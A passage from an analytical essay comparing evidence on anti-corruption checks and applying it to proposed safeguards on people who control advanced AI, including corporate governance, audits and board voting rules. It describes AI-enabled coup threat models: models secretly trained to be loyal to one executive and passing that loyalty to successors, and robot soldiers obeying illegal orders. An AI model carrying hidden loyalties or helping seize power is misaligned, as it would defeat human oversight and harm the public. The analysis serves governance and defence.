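A failed replication usually finds an effect near zero, so a significant reversal is unusual. Drazen and Ozbay suspect a cultural difference between Americans and Spaniards. Both results could also be noise, and the analysis of the original data makes this more likely than the reported significance suggests. It counted nearly 800 choices, but only 80 candidates made them, in eight sessions that were each entirely elected or entirely appointed. Some students were selfish in every round they led. If a few more of them were in the appointed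 sessions by chance, elections would appear to make people generous. Either way, nobody should expect an election by itself to improve a leader's character.

### Drawing lots among the best three

In 1718 the University of Basel began choosing its professors partly by lot, because powerful families had been handing the posts to their relatives. The electors listed up to three qualified candidates, and a lottery decided between them. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, suggest that this method could also keep leaders modest. People chosen by lot know that they were lucky, so they may be less likely than the winners of a contest to conclude that they are exceptional and deserve more.

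They tested the idea on 864 students in Zurich, in groups of six. In a third of the groups, the top scorer in a general knowledge quiz became leader. In another third, a lottery picked the leader from all six members, and in the rest it picked from the top three scorers. The leader then divided money using options adapted from the Lausanne games. Selfishness was far more wasteful in this version. When a leader took an extra 50 points, the five followers lost 300 between them, and when a leader took an extra 150, they lost 900.

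Berger and colleagues emphasise the leaders who were overconfident, meaning that they had overestimated their quiz scores. The model they fitted predicts that a very overconfident leader would choose selfishly 42 per cent of the time after winning the contest and 10 per cent of the time after the draw among three. But their results also allow a count of everyone else:

| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders who chose selfishly | Other leaders who chose selfishly | All leaders who chose selfishly |
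|---|---|---|---|
| Best quiz score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lottery among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |
| Lottery among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |

The draw among three seems to have made overconfident leaders less selfish and other leaders more selfish, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Berger and colleagues set the second group aside because their definition of hubris covers only overconfident people. An organisation that adopted the method would get both kinds of leader, so on these figures it would gain almost nothing.

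Dividing the leaders this way has another problem. The researchers told the students whether they would lead before asking them to estimate their scores. Winning the contest may itself have raised a student's estimate, so the overconfident leaders in different rows may not be the same kind of people. The experiment does not affect the older argument for lotteries, which is that they make it harder for a family or faction to place its own candidate, whatever they do to the winner's character.

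### Is a group safer than one person?

Dividing power among several people is an old safeguard, and Herd would prefer a small group to a single ruler. But in laboratory games, groups have often acted more selfishly than individuals. Group members can share the blame, and one who wants to keep the money can say she is looking after the others.

Whether a group is still safer depends on how it decides. Suppose that a person acting alone would agree to some abuse of power 30 per cent of the time, and that belonging to a group of five doubles this to 60 per cent for each member. If the members decide independently, the chance that the group commits the abuse is:

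| Rule | Each member agrees 30% of the time | Each member agrees 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member can order it | 83% | 99% |
| A majority must agree | 16% | 68% |
| All five must agree | 0.2% | 8% |

With the more selfish members, majority rule is over twice as dangerous as a single ruler, while requiring unanimity is still much safer. But members rarely decide independently. If all five are old friends who always agree with the founder, the group is as dangerous as the founder under any voting rule.

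Requiring unanimity also protects whatever arrangement is already in place. If the controllers of a superintelligence had promised elections in year ten, and cancelling them required everyone's consent, a single honest member could save them. Requiring unanimity to hold the elections would instead let any dishonest member block them. The members would therefore have to decide early, while they still wanted the elections, which decisions require unanimity.

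Brazil's audit teams show an advantage of groups. A mayor who wants to bribe auditors for a clean report has to worry about every member of the team, because any of them could expose the others. This protection depends on people outside the team who would act on what they learned. In a group that controlled everything, members could report a colleague only to the rest of the group.

### How the checks compare

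Ranked by the strength of the evidence, with the best first, the checks come out like this:

| Check | Evidence | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that can lead to punishment | Randomised tests in Brazil and Indonesia | Reductions of between 8 per cent and a third | Most of the corruption remains |
| Near-certain penalties | One sudden change in New York | A 98 per cent fall | Little was at stake |
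| Hope of re-election | Comparisons of Brazilian mayors, including close races | 27 per cent less theft | Ends with the last term |
| Sharing power in a group | Laboratory games | Depends on the voting rule | Members may think alike |
| Choosing leaders partly by lot | One laboratory experiment | Almost none overall | May make some leaders worse |
| Electing leaders instead of appointing them | Two matching laboratory experiments | Opposite results | Possibly no effect at all |

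Audits rank above penalties because towns and villages were audited at random and the result has been found in different places. The New York effect is far bigger, but diplomats who obeyed the law gave up only a convenient parking space. Someone who stood to gain control of a country might accept a much higher risk of punishment. In practice, audits and penalties need to be combined, since records without penalties were not enough in New York for years, and a penalty is useless against a theft that nobody discovers.

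The table doesn't list term limits as a separate check because these studies mostly measure the harm term limits do. Avis and colleagues cite an estimate that term limits for American governors leave voters 6 per cent worse off overall, even after counting the benefit of stopping governors from entrenching themselves. But a governor can entrench himself only so far. If a ruler might otherwise stay for centuries, getting him out could be worth some theft in his last term.

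### When the check goes away

The best-supported checks work by changing what people can get away with, and there is little evidence that they make good conduct a habit. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe found that audit reports published just before an election in Puerto Rico reduced corruption for a while, but the effect had faded by later rounds of audits. Brazilian mayors steal more once they can't run again, although many have just spent four years restraining themselves.

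Fisman and Miguel wanted to know whether diplomats who had got used to obeying the parking rules would keep obeying them if the penalties stopped. They couldn't find out because New York kept the penalties. They mention evidence from Argentina that audits had a lasting effect on corruption, which would fit a change in norms. But officials may also stay honest for years because they think the auditors could come back. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to convince officials that nobody would ever check again, then measure corruption without their knowledge.

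None of these studies measured what officials wanted, so they don't rule out the possibility that checks sometimes improve an official's values. A diplomat who parked legally for three years may have come to prefer parking legally. But nobody has shown that this happens, so a plan that relied on it would be risky.

The checks also depend on people the official can't dismiss. Kuwait's diplomats had no say over the State Department. A Brazilian mayor can't fire the federal comptroller or cancel the election. The comptroller's auditors are well paid and hired through a competitive examination. If the mayor could appoint them himself, the lottery would still select his town just as often, but he could control what the auditors reported.

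## Proposed checks on the people who control advanced AI

Someone who controlled advanced AI might need hardly anyone else to get things done, whereas a Brazilian mayor needs clerks, builders and police, any of whom might talk to the auditors. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI that outperforms top human experts to seize power, even in an established democracy, and proposes checks against this. By the end of 2026, early versions of some of these checks existed in AI companies' rules for their models, in the way the companies choose directors, and in promises to the White House.

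### Coups without accomplices

AI could be openly loyal to one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority. The robots therefore carry out illegal orders in some situations, which could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one when the robots arrived.

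The head of an AI company might also order its AI workers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would do the same to their successors, and an army might eventually buy one. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons or hack the state's robots, while their opponents had nothing as good. Forethought published these scenarios in April 2025 and was describing AI far more capable than any available then.

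Rulers have always had to worry that soldiers and officials would refuse illegal orders, and this worry grows quickly with the number of people a plot needs. Suppose each of *n* plotters has a 1 per cent chance of warning the authorities, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is

0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

If each person in a plot independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 90 per cent with 10 plotters and about one in 23,000 with 1,000. Real plotters choose people they trust, so the protection from needing many people is weaker than in this example, but a large plot is still much harder to keep secret than a small one.

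If a plot relied on a thousand copies of one AI instead of a thousand people, the copies would usually respond to the same order in the same way, because they have the same training. If the AI had a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the plot would have about a 99 per cent chance of going ahead. After the coup, the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him.

### What Forethought recommends

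Forethought proposes rules about what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and enough people with real influence to notice and resist an attempt to seize power. Under these rules, AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or insert a hidden loyalty into an AI system. No single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers responsible for responding to any insurrection.

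To enforce the rules, independent auditors would examine a model's internal workings, training data and training code. Different teams would handle different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that anyone could later check whether someone had altered the model. These measures have to work against senior executives, who are best placed to demand an unrestricted copy.

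Proposed checks include having militaries buy AI from several independent companies, and telling employees, auditors and legislators from all the major parties what the most advanced systems can do and who is using them. Forethought also proposes sharing some dangerous abilities, such as hacking, with several trusted bodies before releasing them more widely. This is meant to keep the abilities from terrorists without giving one person sole access, which would help a dictator.

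Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that some can't be removed without other people's consent, and that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. The second point fits the evidence fairly well. The Lausanne leaders took more when the game offered them a bigger prize, and UN diplomats mostly obeyed the parking rules once they faced penalties for breaking them. The point is less convincing for a controller whose values change over many years, because he would have time to remove the safeguards one by one.

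### An AI that refuses its developer

Developers can train an AI to refuse orders that a decent soldier would refuse. Anthropic trains its AI, Claude, using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published by the California Law Review, quotes a clause telling Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The clause compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. The essay observes that people usually reserve this kind of conscientious objection for those with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors.

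In the 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI committed to not allowing its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding people's participation in civic life. This commitment only limits what OpenAI will permit. Anthropic's clause also covers how the model should respond when Anthropic itself makes the request, which matters more if the concern is the company's own leaders.

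In either case the training might not work. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. The instruction is also hard to apply. Suppose a president postpones an election during a war, citing an emergency law, and the highest court splits on whether the law allows it. An AI running the polling stations would have to decide whose orders to follow. Forethought admits that nobody has a good general answer.

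Even if a model is perfectly trained to refuse, its developer can later train it to comply. The blogger thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic doesn't specify who has to approve changes to the constitution, although he thinks it is too early to make it hard to amend. Anthropic also trains Claude not to resist retraining, which is sensible in case the model turns out to have bad values. But an executive whose request was refused could have the model retrained and ask again, unless the engineers refused to do it. If AI did the engineering, this check would depend on the old model refusing to help create a more obedient successor.

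An article in Lawfare objects that treating Claude as a good person hides the fact that the real power lies with the company that builds and configures it. The clause still has some value, because a refusal by Claude could delay a plot or force its leaders to involve more people. But the clause is only as secure as the arrangements for controlling the company.

### Who controls the companies

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), but the buyers did not get control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, states that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust would elect a majority of the directors. A special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes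 follow those of the public shareholders (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can weigh the public's interests against the investors'. This addresses the version of Dorn's story in which he was honest but the mayor's party demanded money from him. The trust could also help with selection, since the trustees can refuse to appoint directors they distrust. But they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). If an executive gave Claude a dangerous order, the trustees would have to find out and then act through the board.

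*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic hasn't shown the trust can do anything stockholders dislike. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, which let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The designers intended this as a "failsafe" against bad trustees and planned for the required majority to grow as the technology became more powerful.

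*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, October 2026) found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large a majority an override would now require, or whether the founders' special share would count towards it. If it does count, the trust is weakest as a check on the founders, who already have the most control.

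A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI under an agreement reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Its directors are supposed to put the nonprofit's mission first. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical website, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That gives the Foundation a lot to spend on its mission, but also a strong reason to protect the business.

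Paul Christiano, who defined intent alignment, is one director who doesn't sit on both boards. He joined in September 2026 and serves on the safety committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he hoped to help. He asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A veto over releases helps against many dangers, but it wouldn't by itself stop an executive from using an unreleased model inside the company.

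Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's arrangement involves public officials whom the company can't dismiss. But those officials could agree to change the arrangement. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general for changes, should the structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### When the government is the customer

Government leaders could also misuse AI, and an AI company can try to limit this through its contracts. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

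The government argued that elected officials and the law should decide what the armed forces may do. It said a supplier that could forbid lawful operations would have an unelected veto, and might use it during a war. Anthropic argued that existing law did not yet account for AI's ability to combine scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. It also thought current models were too unreliable to kill people without human oversight.

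Forethought's recommendations partly support both sides. Forethought wants contracts to restrict how governments use AI, but also wants governments to oversee any company that could develop powerful weapons. In the debate over secure rulers, cousin_it took the government's demand for every lawful use as evidence that rulers dislike restraint. It is some evidence, although that demand is narrower than one for complete obedience.

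Forethought had hoped that contract terms would last because a government can't rewrite them alone. But the dispute showed that a government can punish one supplier and turn to another. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Such limits are much more likely to last if every capable supplier insists on them or a legislature makes them law.

### Auditors by the end of December

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

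- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them

The companies later agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

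Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic but called it only "a start". The accord does not rule out later laws. Starting with voluntary audits could help the companies and the government learn which checks work before any become compulsory.

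Audits have the best record of any check tested on officials, but the Brazilian auditors worked for the federal government and sent their findings to prosecutors. An AI company will hire its own auditor, and the accord sets no penalty for failing the audit. In that respect, the audit resembles the parking tickets that diplomats in New York could ignore without penalty, although bad publicity might deter an AI company more than the tickets deterred diplomats.

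The auditors might also miss a chief executive who wants to use a model to gain power. The accord's controls cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that hack into systems without permission. A model that did exactly what he wanted could pass tests for these risks. To catch him, the auditors would need to look for hidden loyalties and check who had given the model which orders.

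### Four questions for every check

For each check, the table shows which of the five explanations for Dorn's corruption it addresses, which tested check it resembles, who could remove it, and whether it would still work if the controllers no longer needed human cooperation.

| Check | Explanation it addresses | Closest tested check | Who could remove it | Works without human cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
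| AI trained to refuse | Disinhibition and value change, by blocking the act | Human agents who refused to cheat | The developer, by retraining the AI | Yes, if nobody can retrain or replace it |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Disinhibition | Brazilian audits | Whoever gives the auditors access | Only if someone can act on the findings |
| Anthropic's trust | Selection and incentives | Leaders who need re-election | Enough stockholders, under the 2023 design | No |
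| OpenAI's Foundation | Selection and incentives | Leaders who need re-election | OpenAI and the attorneys general, by agreement | No |
| Contract limits on government | Disinhibition | Penalties for diplomats | The government, by changing supplier | Only if the AI itself enforces them |
| White House accord | Disinhibition and bad information | Parking tickets without penalties | Each company | No |
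| Several independent AI suppliers | Disinhibition | Power shared in a group | Anyone who gains a big enough lead | Yes, while their systems remain evenly matched |

The comparisons in the third column are loose, and nobody has tested any of these checks on someone with a superintelligence. The last column probably matters most. Suppose the trust elects new directors, who dismiss a chief executive for misusing Claude. Today the staff would lock him out of the building and the computers. If AI loyal to him ran both, the directors could not enforce the dismissal, even though it was valid.

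Most of these checks do little about value change itself. Short terms would address it more directly, but the founders' special share at Anthropic has no fixed end date. The company's trustees serve one-year terms, but loops notes that they elect their own successors.

### Five people and four votes

Consider a board of five people who control an intent-aligned superintelligence and need four votes to change its instructions. One instruction is to hold free elections in year ten. In year eight, the chair wants to cancel them. If each member independently votes to cancel with probability *p*, the chance that the motion passes is

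5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Chance that each member votes to cancel | Chance that the motion passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 80% | 74% |

The rule protects elections very well if the members still want them about as much as they did at the start. A corrupt chair has to win over three colleagues, and any two honest members can stop him. The rule also protects against one member acting on a whim or giving in to a threat against their family.

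Suppose instead that eight years of deference and flattery have raised each member's chance of voting to cancel from 10 per cent to 80 per cent. The motion will probably pass, and an auditor would find nothing wrong, because the members followed the procedure and nobody bribed or threatened them. Even at 30 per cent, if the members decided afresh every year, the chance that at least one vote to cancel would succeed within 30 years would be about 61 per cent.

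Bringing new members onto a five-person board would make a motion to cancel less likely to pass. Suppose the motion needs four votes. If two members were newcomers with a 10 per cent chance of voting to cancel, and the other three each had an 80 per cent chance, it would have only about a 10 per cent chance of passing. Somebody outside the board would have to choose the newcomers, however, since rulers tend to pick allies like themselves.

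The voting rule also covers only changes to the instructions. If the instructions already let the chair order anything legal, he could ask the AI to draft an emergency law, find votes for it in parliament and then postpone the elections lawfully. If he had a private copy of the AI without the restrictions, he would need no votes. The board's rule therefore depends on the kind of security against senior insiders that Forethought recommends.

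### What the checks could cost

Checks could delay an urgent response to a rival. If another country's AI attacked the power grid, the board might need four votes to let its own AI respond while two members were asleep and a third was unsure. To avoid this delay, the board could allow any two members to suspend a rule for 48 hours. But leaders often use emergencies to escape restraint, and an AI adviser could help a chair find a new emergency each time a suspension expired. Forethought warns that cautious rules can reduce productivity, which makes them harder to introduce and gives a power-seeking leader an excuse to remove them.

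A rule that makes bad changes difficult also makes good ones difficult. Suppose the board discovers that its original instructions were unjust, and each member has a 70 per cent chance of voting to correct them. The correction has an 84 per cent chance of passing by simple majority, but only 53 per cent if it needs four votes. If the board is very long-lived, a mistake made in its first year could last for centuries. One remedy is to require four votes only for changes that reduce other people's power over the board, such as cancelling an election, and a simple majority for the rest, although members would then argue about which changes needed four votes.

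If an AI refuses to help anyone gain power illegitimately, the people who define "illegitimate" have considerable power themselves. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits partly for this reason. An AI that ran a country's tax office might have to decide whether a new government had the right to give it orders, using a definition that a few employees of a private company had written years earlier. Forethought proposes that developers publish their rules and let many independent groups test how models apply them. Outsiders could then find bad definitions before they caused harm, but would have no vote on replacing them.
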